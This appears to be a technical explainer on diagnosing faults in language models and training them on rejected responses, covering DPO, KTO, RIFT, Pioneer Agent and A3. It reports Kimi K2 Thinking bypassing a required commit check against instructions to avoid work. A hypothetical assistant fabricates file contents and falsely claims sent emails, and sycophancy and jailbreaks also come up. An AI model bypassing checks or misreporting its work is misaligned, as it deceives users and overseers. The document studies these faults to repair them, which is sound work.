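Neither result is conclusive. A clear prohibition can also restrain a model that would otherwise do what it shouldn't, and a conflict may just draw the model's attention to an option it had overlooked. One edit can also change several things. If the office assistant invents more when the file is longer, the cause may be the extra work, or the tool may fail more often on long files. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, add that some causes have no visible effect until others are removed. In one of their tests, changing the country in a document had no effect until they had removed several stronger influences.

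The essay on warning shots combines several of these tests. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit its work, but existing errors in the code blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and when asked about the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors. This suggests that Kimi was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task. The researchers also let it choose how broad a review its work would get, and it did not choose a narrower review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing all the errors. They found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove, but they note that the model may have recognised the test or found it confusing. Under the Codex definition, the shortcuts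 probably count as misalignment.

**Comparing versions of the model** can show at which stage of training a fault became more common. Suppose the office assistant invented file contents in 4% of responses after SFT and 22% after RL. The developer would then look closely at the rewards and tasks used in RL, though the comparison doesn't show which of them was responsible. It also doesn't prove that the current model can still do what the earlier one did, because training can erase a skill. The developer can also compare the two versions' internal features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe doing this before and after a problematic fine-tuning to find the features that changed most.

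### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

If asked why it didn't open the file, the assistant may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its original response, because its answer is also generated text.

Aditya and Gerson found such a mismatch in Kimi K2.5. The model was asked to improve an email to investors, and the company's documents showed that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. Kimi often disclosed this or raised other concerns in the email, and it gave many reasons for doing so, including legal risk and harm to investors. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate of these disclosures from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason Kimi gave most often.

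Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of what influences them. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other model did, so the researchers found no evidence of special knowledge, at least in these two models. Three tools for reading activations did not help an outside model make such predictions.

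A model's reasoning can still suggest what to test. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the essay on warning shots, draws possible explanations from the reasoning a model writes before it acts, then tests them by changing the environment. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and varying the number of errors supported that explanation. If the office assistant claims that it skipped a file to save time, the developer can give it a mix of two-page and 80-page files. If it invents the contents of both equally often, saving time is probably not the reason.

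## Training directly on rejected responses

The office assistant's developer now has a set of confirmed faults, sorted by kind, with likely causes for some. The model needs to learn what to write as well as what to avoid, and a rejected response is only an example of what to avoid. The developer may still want to train the model on the rejected responses as they are, because writing a better response to each prompt takes time.

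### What one rejection changes

Suppose the model is choosing its next token from three options: A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. It picks A, and the filter rejects the response. The right token was C, but the log doesn't record this.

The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A training step that makes A less likely lowers A's logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other logit by that token's own probability, each multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1, A's logit falls by 0.4, B's rises by 0.3 and C's rises by 0.1. Each probability then changes in proportion to e raised to that amount:

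A: 0.6 × e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.402

B: 0.3 × e^(0.3) ≈ 0.405

C: 0.1 × e^(0.1) ≈ 0.111

These add up to 0.918, and dividing each by this total gives new probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. A has lost 0.16, and 87% of that has gone to B, only because B was already more likely than C. A second such step would give 0.23, 0.64 and 0.13, so the model would usually write B, which is also wrong.

If the developer knows that C is right, a step of the same size can do much more.

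| Training step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Make A less likely | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Make C more likely | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

A rejection is therefore most useful by itself when the model's other likely responses are good. On the budget prompt, for example, the assistant already offers a draft honestly in many runs, so making the false claim about the email less likely would probably make those offers more common. But if the assistant invents the contents of a contract in nearly every run, making one invention less likely will mostly make other inventions more likely.

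### Training on a better and a worse response

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, give its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β × [ log(π_θ(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

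- x is the prompt, y_w the better response and y_l the worse one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a reference model, usually a fixed copy from before the training.
- Each log(π_θ ÷ π_ref) is the change in a response's log-probability. An increase of 1 makes the response about 2.7 times as likely.
- The difference between the two changes is the margin, which grows when the better response gains on the worse one.
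- β sets how quickly the loss levels off as the margin grows. A larger β generally keeps the model closer to the reference.
- σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and −log turns values near 1 into a small loss.

Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The gradient that increases the margin is proportional to 1 − σ(β × margin), so it shrinks as the margin grows. With β at 0.1, this factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 5 and 0.007 at a margin of 50.

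A pair also helps show which part of a response was wrong. In the budget conversation, the rejected response and the reviewer's correction both begin "I've corrected the totals". The change in log-probability for this shared opening is the same in both terms, so it cancels, and the loss depends only on what follows. Without the correction, training would make the whole rejected response less likely, including the opening, even though the assistant had corrected the totals.

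### When the better response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when the better response becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, these two results of training have the same loss:

| Change in better response | Change in worse response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (7.4 times as likely) | −3 (20 times less likely) | 2 − (−3) = 5 | −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 |
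| −5 (about 150 times less likely) | −10 (about 22,000 times less likely) | −5 − (−10) = 5 | −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 |

Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the better response's probability. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. For example, the office assistant might stop claiming to have sent emails but start answering "Done!", or it might refuse to correct the spreadsheet at all.

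Displacement can happen because the same weights produce both responses. When training makes the worse response less likely, it can also make similar text less likely, including much of the better response.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can have the same problem as DPO. GRPO is an RL method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the rest of the group. Deng, Ren and colleagues found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) that penalising wrong responses can leave correct ones hardly more likely than before, or less likely. Most of the affected examples involved responses that were almost correct or had a formatting problem.

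To reduce the problem, Deng and colleagues find the tokens in wrong responses whose penalties most lower the probability of correct responses, and penalise those tokens less. This improved GRPO on mathematics problems, but only in tests on small models (0.5 to 3 billion weights). In related work, they blame displacement for the collapse of GRPO training in a system that uses a search tool over several turns, and report that adding a simple term to the loss keeps that training stable.

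One remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss for the better response, multiplied by a small weight, to the DPO loss. The SFT loss increases when the better response becomes less likely. With a weight of 0.1, the added term changes by −0.2 when the better response's log-probability rises by 2, and by +0.5 when it falls by 5. Adding these changes to the DPO loss gives 0.27 and 0.97, so the result in the table where the better response became more likely now has the lower loss. Too large a weight would mostly teach the model to copy the better responses, so the developer has to test several values.

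The developer should also measure the log-probability of the better responses in pairs kept out of training. If it falls sharply while the DPO loss improves, the developer should read some of the model's new responses to see what it now writes instead.

### Choosing useful worse responses

Choosing worse responses that look nothing like the better ones might avoid displacement, but a model may learn little from obvious mistakes. Di and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Its responses scored highest when they had the right format, a wrong answer and reasoning that a reward model rated highly. Correct answers scored low, and badly formatted responses scored −1.

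The researchers then applied DPO to three models already trained with RL on mathematics. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected ones were convincing wrong solutions. For comparison, they also tried ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected responses. These mostly contained logical errors, while the convincing ones more often applied a wrong theorem or fact within otherwise coherent reasoning.

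Averaged over seven benchmarks, the models' published scores rose by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points with the convincing solutions and fell by 0.7, 4.4 and 0.6 points with the ordinary ones. The gains are smaller than the 2.03% reported in the paper's abstract, and differences of about half a point could be chance. The 4.4-point loss is stronger evidence that DPO can harm a model when the worse responses are badly chosen.

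Training on convincing mistakes may also be more likely to cause displacement, since Deng and colleagues found it mostly in examples with almost correct responses. Developers who use such mistakes should watch the probability of the better responses especially closely.

The response marked as worse must also be wrong. In another experiment, Di and colleagues dropped this requirement, allowing responses with correct answers to be marked as worse. DPO then lowered the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3% to 27.0%, whereas DPO with the requirement raised it to 34.5%. False rejections in a log could cause similar damage.

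### Methods that need no pair

Most logs contain few pairs, because a user who presses the thumbs-down button usually hasn't seen another response to the same prompt.

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make generated text less repetitive, is an early method for such cases. For each token that the model should avoid, it uses the loss

−log(1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. At 0.6 the loss is 0.92, and at 0.05 it is only 0.05, so little pressure remains once the token is rare. The method works best when the developer knows exactly which tokens are at fault. In the budget response, that would be the claim about the email, since the words about the totals were true.

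Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each response. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Leaving out optional weights, the loss for a bad response is

1 − σ(β × (z − r))

Here r is the change in the response's log-probability since training began, and z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. For a good response, r and z swap places. If β is 0.1 and z is 0, the loss for a bad response starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when its log-probability has dropped by 10. The loss can't fall below 0, so making a bad response even rarer reduces it less and less. KTO suits a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and a developer can give the two labels different weights if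 one is much more common.

### Weighting each response by its score

It may seem simpler to multiply the ordinary SFT loss by a score r, positive for good responses and negative for bad ones:

−r × log π(y|x)

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails. The loss is −r log π, where r is the response's reward and π is the probability that the model gives it. A bad response has a negative reward, so its loss falls without limit as π approaches 0. The slope of the loss is −r ÷ π. If r is −0.2, the slope is 2 when π is 0.1, but 200 when π is 0.001. Training therefore pushes hardest on responses that the model has almost stopped producing, and can destroy what it learned from good ones.

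Their method, reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT), keeps the logarithm for good responses but uses

−r × π(y|x)

for bad ones. With r at −0.2, this loss stays between 0 and 0.2, and its slope with respect to the probability is always 0.2.

With this formula, the penalty would hardly change the model, because its effect on the weights is proportional to the probability of the whole response, which is usually tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Applying the formula to each token separately would avoid the problem.

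To test RIFT, Liu and colleagues had models write eight solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and gave correct solutions a score of 1 and wrong ones −0.2. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | Before training | Correct solutions only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
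| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |

RIFT's advantage over training on correct solutions alone was largest for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that most often produced both correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. It did so on 85% of problems, compared with 32% for Qwen3-1.7B. The exact penalty made little difference. In repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, penalties of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 led to average scores of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%.

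The comparison with DPO is less fair. Liu and colleagues paired each of the model's solutions with the reference solution, and whenever the model's solution was correct, they marked the reference solution as worse even though it was also correct. About two thirds of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions were correct, so a large share of the pairs may have trained the model away from correct solutions. RIFT has a clearer advantage in memory. It needed 20 gigabytes for this model, while DPO needed 43 because it also has to load the reference model.

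### Learning only from failures

Some models can improve even when trained only on their failures. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using an automatic checker to mark the solutions. At each stage, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The researchers trained one version only to make correct solutions more likely and another only to make wrong ones less likely, a method they call negative sample reinforcement. They compared both with PPO and GRPO, two RL methods that use correct and wrong solutions.

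They measured success by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem from n solutions, of which c are correct, they used

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. For example, if 2 of 10 solutions are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or 78%.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct solutions made it better at the first attempt, but with more than eight attempts it solved fewer problems than the original model, because it had concentrated on a few familiar solutions and lost others that also worked. Training it only on wrong solutions improved the results at almost every number of attempts and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO.

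The difference was greater for Qwen3-4B, which the researchers ran without its usual written thinking. After training only on wrong solutions, it solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts. GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Training only on correct solutions did not improve the model and made it clearly worse on two of the three benchmarks. The NeurIPS version by Zhu and colleagues adds a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reaches the same general conclusion.

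The single-token example helps explain these results. When a wrong token loses probability, most of it goes to other tokens that were already likely, and in a capable model these often include the right one. Zhu and colleagues' analysis also multiplies each change by the rejected token's probability, so the example's probabilities would end at about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11, but B would still gain the most. They conclude that the method refines the model's existing knowledge rather than teaching it something new. The method is therefore better suited to correcting the office assistant's false claims about emails than to teaching it a language it has barely learned.

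They also recommend keeping some training on correct solutions. Their preferred method trains on both correct and incorrect solutions but gives more weight to the incorrect ones, and it performed better overall than PPO and GRPO.

A developer can't expect the same results from a stored log of rejected responses. Zhu and colleagues' models wrote new solutions throughout training, so once a mistake became rare, it was seldom penalized again. If token B was also wrong, the model would start to write it more often, and the checker would then reject B as well. Training on a stored log keeps penalizing the old mistakes however rare they have become, and it doesn't penalize new ones. A loss that limits the penalty, such as KTO or RIFT, is safer for stored data.

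### Imitating failed reasoning

All of these methods make rejected responses less likely, but imitating failures can sometimes help. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for mathematics problems and for MMLU, a set of questions on many subjects. They then used SFT to train other models on the reasoning behind either correct or wrong final answers, using equal numbers of examples.

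Models trained to imitate wrong mathematics solutions did better on unfamiliar kinds of task, scoring on average 12 points higher on general reasoning than models trained on correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the general reasoning scores were 75.8% with wrong solutions and 65.9% with correct ones. On mathematics itself, the model trained on correct solutions did better, scoring 68.2% compared with 63.8%. Training on both kinds together gave 76.7% on general reasoning and 67.4% on mathematics, nearly as high as training on correct solutions alone.

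A solution can reach a wrong answer through mostly sound reasoning. In one published example, a graph shows a car's total distance rising to a height of 8 units over five hours. According to the graph's labels, each unit represents 20 miles, but the model uses 40. It then correctly divides its total of 320 miles by five and gives a speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A model that imitates this solution learns many useful reasoning steps along with one misreading of the graph.

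Many of the solutions marked wrong may also have been correct. Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the failures. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 failed mathematics solutions (71%) to evaluation errors, meaning that the answer key was wrong or the checker misread a correct answer. If those labels are accurate, the models trained to imitate failed mathematics solutions were mostly imitating correct solutions that had been wrongly rejected.

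Only 23% of the MMLU failures were evaluation errors, and imitating these failures helped much less. Compared with imitating correct reasoning, it raised results by 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 points on other unfamiliar tasks. This difference fits the explanation that much of the larger benefit came from sound solutions, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. To settle this, someone would have to repeat the experiment using only failures that people had confirmed.

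Di and colleagues also tested this kind of imitation, but on three models that had already gone through RL. It lowered each model's average score on seven benchmarks, by 1.8, 0.3 and 1.3 points. Perhaps these models had already learned the useful steps, so imitation mostly taught them the mistakes.

This may also explain why imitating failed responses and penalising them can both work. Imitation teaches the model the good steps along with the mistake, and a penalty makes both less likely. A model that is still learning to reason at length can gain from the good steps, while one that already reasons well may benefit more from a penalty, especially if the penalty can be limited to the mistake.

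Tian and colleagues also propose a way to train on correct and wrong solutions together without sorting them. Their method gives more weight to examples on which the model has made little recent progress, which were often wrong solutions. Compared with ordinary mixed training, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 65.6% to 67.3% on general reasoning and from 52.7% to 55.2% on mathematics.

None of this justifies training the office assistant to imitate its false claims about emails. Each claim is a single sentence with no useful reasoning behind it, and a model trained on such claims would learn to make them more often.

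### How Cursor learns from declined suggestions

Cursor's code-completion model can always safely show nothing instead of a bad suggestion, so it can learn something useful from a declined suggestion even if nobody supplies a better one. In Jain's simplified scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a declined one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0, so a suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

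More generally, if acceptance earns a and rejection costs b, the threshold is

b ÷ (a + b)

With Cursor's values, a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance gets an average score of 0.35, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. To raise the threshold to 40%, a developer could score accepted suggestions 0.6 and rejected ones −0.4. Cursor's real score also depends on the length of a suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

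Cursor chose to change the model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions, rather than add a separate filter to hide them. Jain cites a 2022 investigation which found that GitHub Copilot used such a filter. Copilot estimated a score for each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

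The training uses a policy gradient, a rule for changing the weights θ so that the average score J rises:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the score, and E is the average over the model's actions. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights.

The formula averages over the current model's actions, so data from an earlier version no longer fits it. After each update, Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions before the next step. Release and collection together take one and a half to two hours. This is practical for a model that handles over 400 million requests a day, but few developers have so much feedback or can release new models so often.

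The selective labels problem arises here too, because users can't accept a suggestion they never see. Policy gradient methods depend on some randomness in the model's actions. If the model occasionally made a suggestion where it usually stays silent, users' responses would show whether they have begun to want one.

Silence wouldn't work for the office assistant, because an empty reply to a request would usually be a fault too. The assistant needs examples of a good alternative, such as an honest statement that it couldn't open a file.

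### Which method suits which log

| What the log contains | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A better and a worse response to the same prompt | DPO | Whether the better response becomes less likely |
| Separate responses marked good or bad | KTO | Whether the bad responses were really faulty |
| Known words or phrases to avoid | Unlikelihood training | Whether the model simply says the same thing in other words |
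| Several stored responses to each prompt, with reliable scores | A score-weighted loss with a limited penalty, such as RIFT | Whether the penalty has any effect on long responses |
| Prompts with a reliable checker for new responses | Negative reinforcement, with some training on successes | Whether the model can already produce a good response |
| Long reasoning with a wrong final answer | SFT on a mixture of correct and failed reasoning | Whether results on familiar tasks get worse |
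| Accepted and declined suggestions, with silence as an option | RL with a score for each outcome | Whether the model becomes silent when it could help |
| Rejected responses only, with no checker and no good alternative | Write corrections before training | Whether the corrections themselves are sound |

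## Writing corrected examples and repairing what caused the fault

A corrected example pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. Developers can write such examples for prompts no user has sent yet, so the examples can cover a whole kind of fault, not only the cases in the log. But new examples may not help for long if the cause of the fault, such as a reward that favours the old behaviour, remains.

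### Building the examples

The office assistant describes files without opening them when the user asks for an overview. Its developer first writes down that it should open a file before describing it and tell the user if the file won't open. Without the second instruction, the assistant would have nothing to imitate when a file won't open, and it might go back to guessing.

The developer then writes several hundred more prompts like those that confirmed this kind of fault and runs each one several times. The assistant invents file contents in only 22% of its responses to such prompts, so most prompts will produce at least one response in which it opens the file. A program can check for the tool call, and a reviewer can compare the summary with the file.

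If the model never responds well, a person or a stronger "teacher" model has to write the response, but teachers make mistakes too. Kumaresan and colleagues had a teacher write conversations for their Tamil chatbot. One conversation gave the wrong founder and year for the Tamil Wikipedia, and the teacher twice marked it as correct. A second model then checked a random sample of 600 conversations and flagged 12 errors, all of them real. But it flagged 42% of the answers that followed an unhelpful web search, because they invented details or didn't mention that the search had failed. A small random check can easily miss a problem that is concentrated in one type of example.

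The training set also needs contrasting examples, often called hard negatives, which are near-identical prompts for which the old behaviour was right. For example, the assistant doesn't need to open a file if the user has pasted the file's text into the message. Without examples of this, it might start to call the file tool for every summary. Kumaresan and colleagues taught their chatbot to correct itself when a user objected, so they added conversations in which the user was wrong and the chatbot kept its answer.

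Replay data protects what the model already does well, but there is no standard amount. Atreja and colleagues make it 10–20% of the training set for small models with one narrow job. Kumaresan and colleagues used 61–73% for a chatbot, which has many more abilities to lose.

These shares can be misleading when responses differ in length. If the developer trains on 500 file summaries of 300 tokens each and 500 replay responses of 30 tokens each, replay makes up half of the examples but only 9% of the tokens. When the loss counts every token equally, the summaries will affect training much more than the replay responses.

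After training, the developer compares the new model with the old one, and ideally also with a control model trained the same way on replay data alone. The control shows whether the corrected examples caused the change or any further training would have had the same effect.

### How Pioneer Agent repairs a model

Pioneer Agent, which Atreja and colleagues built, carries out these steps automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large general-purpose model, controls the system, which repairs much smaller models. The system starts from a log that records a verdict and a reason for each response, and a corrected answer for each failure.

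The system groups the failures and marks each group as trainable or external. External failures come from badly designed prompts, mismatched formats or requests with no clear answer, and more training won't correct them. The system also leaves out individual examples that would teach something false, such as a mathematics problem in which someone had changed "bought" to "didn't buy" but kept the original answer.

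For each trainable group, the system writes probes, which are new inputs that should cause the same failure. If the model confuses two labels, the probes are requests that lie between them. If the model fails on long inputs, the system takes inputs it handled correctly and lengthens them until the model starts to fail. The probes show whether the weakness is systematic, and the ones the model fails become training material.

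The training set consists of 40–60% corrected examples, 25–35% contrasting examples and 10–20% replay data. The system adds corrected examples if the model misses too many cases, and contrasting examples if the model raises too many false alarms. The system trains from the original base model each time, so returning to an earlier training set also restores the earlier behaviour.

By default, the system accepts a new model only if it gets at least 96% of the logged failures right and causes no more than two regressions in a sample of earlier successes. The model must also meet the regression limit on the previous round's test set. If a new version scores lower than the last one, the system rolls back to the previous version.

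How strict a limit of two regressions is depends on the size of the sample. In one test the sample had 198 responses, so two regressions would have been about 1%. If the office assistant began to fail on 1% of the 970,000 sound responses it gives each month, it would produce 9,700 new faults a month.

### The intent-classification case

In this test, a small model sorted requests by what the user wanted, choosing from 30 labels such as "translate" and "change language". It chose correctly for 2,546 of 2,999 requests, or 84.9%. Pioneer Agent found that many of the 453 failures came from confusing particular labels with each other. For example, the model mislabeled 40 questions about flight status, 39 of them as "time", apparently because they began with "how long".

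The system wrote 1,254 training examples, including translation requests that sounded like requests to change the language, and requests to change the language that sounded like translation requests. The retrained model correctly labelled 450 of the 453 cases it had previously got wrong (99.3%) and 197 of the 198 it had previously got right.

Atreja and colleagues describe this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. Those failures had also supplied training examples, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. The result shows that the model learned the corrections, but not how well it would label new requests.

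One of the three remaining failures was a mistake in the data, which labelled a question about the weather as one about a replacement bank card. The system added 17 examples to correct the other two, and the score fell to 98.5%. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the new examples interfered with what the model had learned, but the drop amounts to about four requests, and chance differences between training runs could also explain it. Rolling back was sensible either way, because the extra examples had brought no improvement.

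### What AdaptFT-Bench measured

Atreja and colleagues also built AdaptFT-Bench, a set of seven artificial logs, to compare Pioneer Agent with naive retraining. They took questions from public benchmarks and added typing errors, false premises, hidden instructions and other noise. Each log came in three stages, in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of the entries were harmful to train on. Naive retraining used every entry, including some of the model's own uncorrected mistakes.

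| Task and model | Naive retraining, before noise → end | Pioneer Agent, before noise → best |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 71.6 → 64.7 | 75.9 → 81.2 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8 → 14.5 | 27.8 → 34.8 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9 → 55.8 | 74.2 → 78.4 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2 3B | 34.0 → 33.1 | 73.5 → 76.1 |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 74.4 → 72.5 | 89.0 → 90.3 |
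| News summaries, Qwen3-8B | 10.9 → 6.5 | 38.9 → 43.1 |
| Dialogue summaries, Qwen3-8B | 21.7 → 16.8 | 35.6 → 41.4 |

The summary scores measure overlap with a reference summary, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

Pioneer Agent finished 43 points ahead of naive retraining on trivia, a gap that the paper's abstract reports as a loss caused by naive retraining. Naive retraining lost less than one point on trivia, and the two methods were already 39.5 points apart before any noise was introduced, so the noise did not cause most of that gap. Naive retraining's largest loss over the three stages was 6.9 points, and it gained 2.9 points on science questions. Pioneer Agent also had up to two attempts at each stage and kept its best model, while naive retraining had one attempt.

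In a more controlled test, every method had correct answers to train on. Pioneer Agent reached 72.2% on 572 mathematics questions, compared with 64.4% for naive retraining and 71.2% for training on clean examples alone, which is a difference of about six questions from Pioneer Agent. On noisy questions, Pioneer Agent's model did slightly worse than the model trained only on clean examples (61.7% against 62.6%), although Atreja and colleagues suggest that practice on such questions made it more robust. Leaving out harmful material therefore seems to explain most of the benefit in this test.

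The researchers' company sells small models of this kind, and all the logs are synthetic or built from public benchmarks, so an independent test on a real log would be much stronger evidence.

### Starting from a single report

A serious safety failure may need repair before the log contains many examples of it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that starts from one example of unsafe behaviour.

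A model first suggests what in the prompt caused the failure. The system then proposes related explanations, each differing from an earlier one in at most two ways, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation. For each explanation, it writes 20 prompts that should trigger the fault and 20 harmless counterparts. It uses the results to choose what to try next. After ten rounds it has 50 to 60 explanations, and it leaves some of the most unusual ones out of training to test whether the repair works on them too.

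One of the faults was sycophancy, in which a model agrees too readily with the user. In the harmful prompts, the user rejected a correct answer, and in the harmless ones, the first answer was wrong and the model should have changed it. A model can't pass both kinds of prompt by always agreeing or by never changing its answer.

The system then tried 30 combinations of training settings and data shares to find one that reduced failures below 5% while losing no more than one percentage point on tests of general ability. On the unusual sycophancy prompts, the repaired Qwen2.5-7B failed 5.3% of the time and resisted a valid correction 1.1% of the time.

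The correction was less complete on tests by other researchers. On one, the model's sycophancy fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. On another, its score for political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. General ability hardly changed. The sycophancy tests differ, so 5.3% and 42.0% aren't directly comparable, but the outside result suggests that sycophancy remained in forms the system's own prompts didn't cover.

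Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that caused the worst responses and trained the model on corrected versions of those responses. The model still failed on 19% of the validation prompts and wrongly refused 8.3% of harmless ones. The researchers think their system did better because it adapted its prompts to earlier results and adjusted the balance between harmful and harmless examples.

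Settings that work for one model can badly damage another. When Zhang and colleagues applied their manual settings for Qwen to Llama 3.1 8B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. Their system avoided this by making 85% of the training data ordinary examples, but sycophantic failures then fell by only just over two percentage points. The researchers recommend adding the corrected examples to the model's original post-training data instead of training the model on them afterwards.

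### Does a written pattern lead to better examples?

The strongest reason to diagnose faults before writing examples would be that diagnosis leads to better examples. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.2 1B. The system sampled 50 errors from a validation set, sorted them into groups and wrote a strategy for each group. It then followed these strategies to create new examples from the existing training data, so the validation questions never entered the training. A different model scored the new examples, and the system rewrote any batch that scored below 7 out of 10.

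With 1,000 original training examples, the model's scores on four tests were on average 32% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of this gain comes from HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four possible answers to each question, where the score rose from 24.2%, about the level of guessing, to 51.2%. On the other three tests, the gains were between 2.0 and 3.2 percentage points.

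In a separate comparison, removing the written patterns from the system lowered the HellaSwag score from 39.0% to 35.2%. On science questions, the difference was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Song and colleagues' results are some evidence that written patterns help, but only on one task and for one very small model.

### A repair that broke as much as it fixed

Kumaresan and colleagues repaired their chatbot repeatedly, starting with three short rounds of training on failures they had observed. After the third round, the chatbot included a helpline number in 7 of 10 replies to users in distress, up from none after the first. But the training data included paraphrases of some test prompts, and the researchers found no improvement in everyday conversation when they tested prompts kept out of training. The chatbot also still explained how to turn off security logs on an office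 laptop, even after training on 47 examples of refusing that request.

After the public preview, the chatbot's developers built corrections from its mistakes. Each example kept the wrong reply in the conversation, added an objection from the user and trained the model only on the corrected reply. In a first trial, training with the corrections scored 3.0 points higher than training on replay data alone, but two replay runs had differed from each other by 8.5 points, so the gain may have been noise. In a repeat with three runs of each, training with the corrections scored 2.2 points lower than replay.

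The researchers revised the data and trained again. The new versions got 12 of 25 tool calls exactly right, down from 14, and two of them gave their name as "Sangam". An AI assistant compared 108 pairs of old and new replies and found as many new failures as fixes. No person repeated the comparison, so the count is approximate. Still, a developer who checked only the original failures would have seen the fixes and missed the new problems.

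There were several possible reasons. Repair examples made up 27% of the data, and thousands of the corrections began with an apology. The training program also stored the weights with too little precision, so rounding erased most of the small adjustments and only about 1% of the weights changed. The researchers did not establish which of these mattered.

They then started again from the base model with all the data they had. Conversation improved, but the score for translation into Tamil fell from 54.3 to 47.6. Translation supplied only 1.4% of the tokens the model learned to write. For the final version, they raised this to 20.6% and changed several other settings. The translation score rose to 56.9. On 100 new prompts, a judge model clearly preferred the final version to the preview version, but did not clearly prefer it to the version that translated poorly. Rebalancing the whole training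 set seems to have helped more than adding another layer of repairs, but the researchers changed too many things at once to say why.

### Repairs outside the examples

**The reward or rubric.** Suppose the office assistant's reward model gives an invented summary 0.7 and an honest statement that the file wouldn't open 0.4. The developer could add a rubric that checks the record of tool calls:

| Response | New score |
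|---|---|
| Good summary of a file that the assistant opened | 1 |
| Honest report of a failed attempt | 0.5 |
| Claim of failure with no attempt | 0 |
| Description of an unopened file | 0 |

Without the third row, the assistant could learn to avoid work by claiming that files won't open. Before training, the developer should score some stored responses with the new rubric and check that the honest ones now score higher than the others.

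If the fault came from an RL task in which the file tool never worked, the developer should repair the tool and confirm that an honest attempt can succeed. A few tasks with a deliberately broken tool are still useful if an honest report of the failure receives more reward than a guess.

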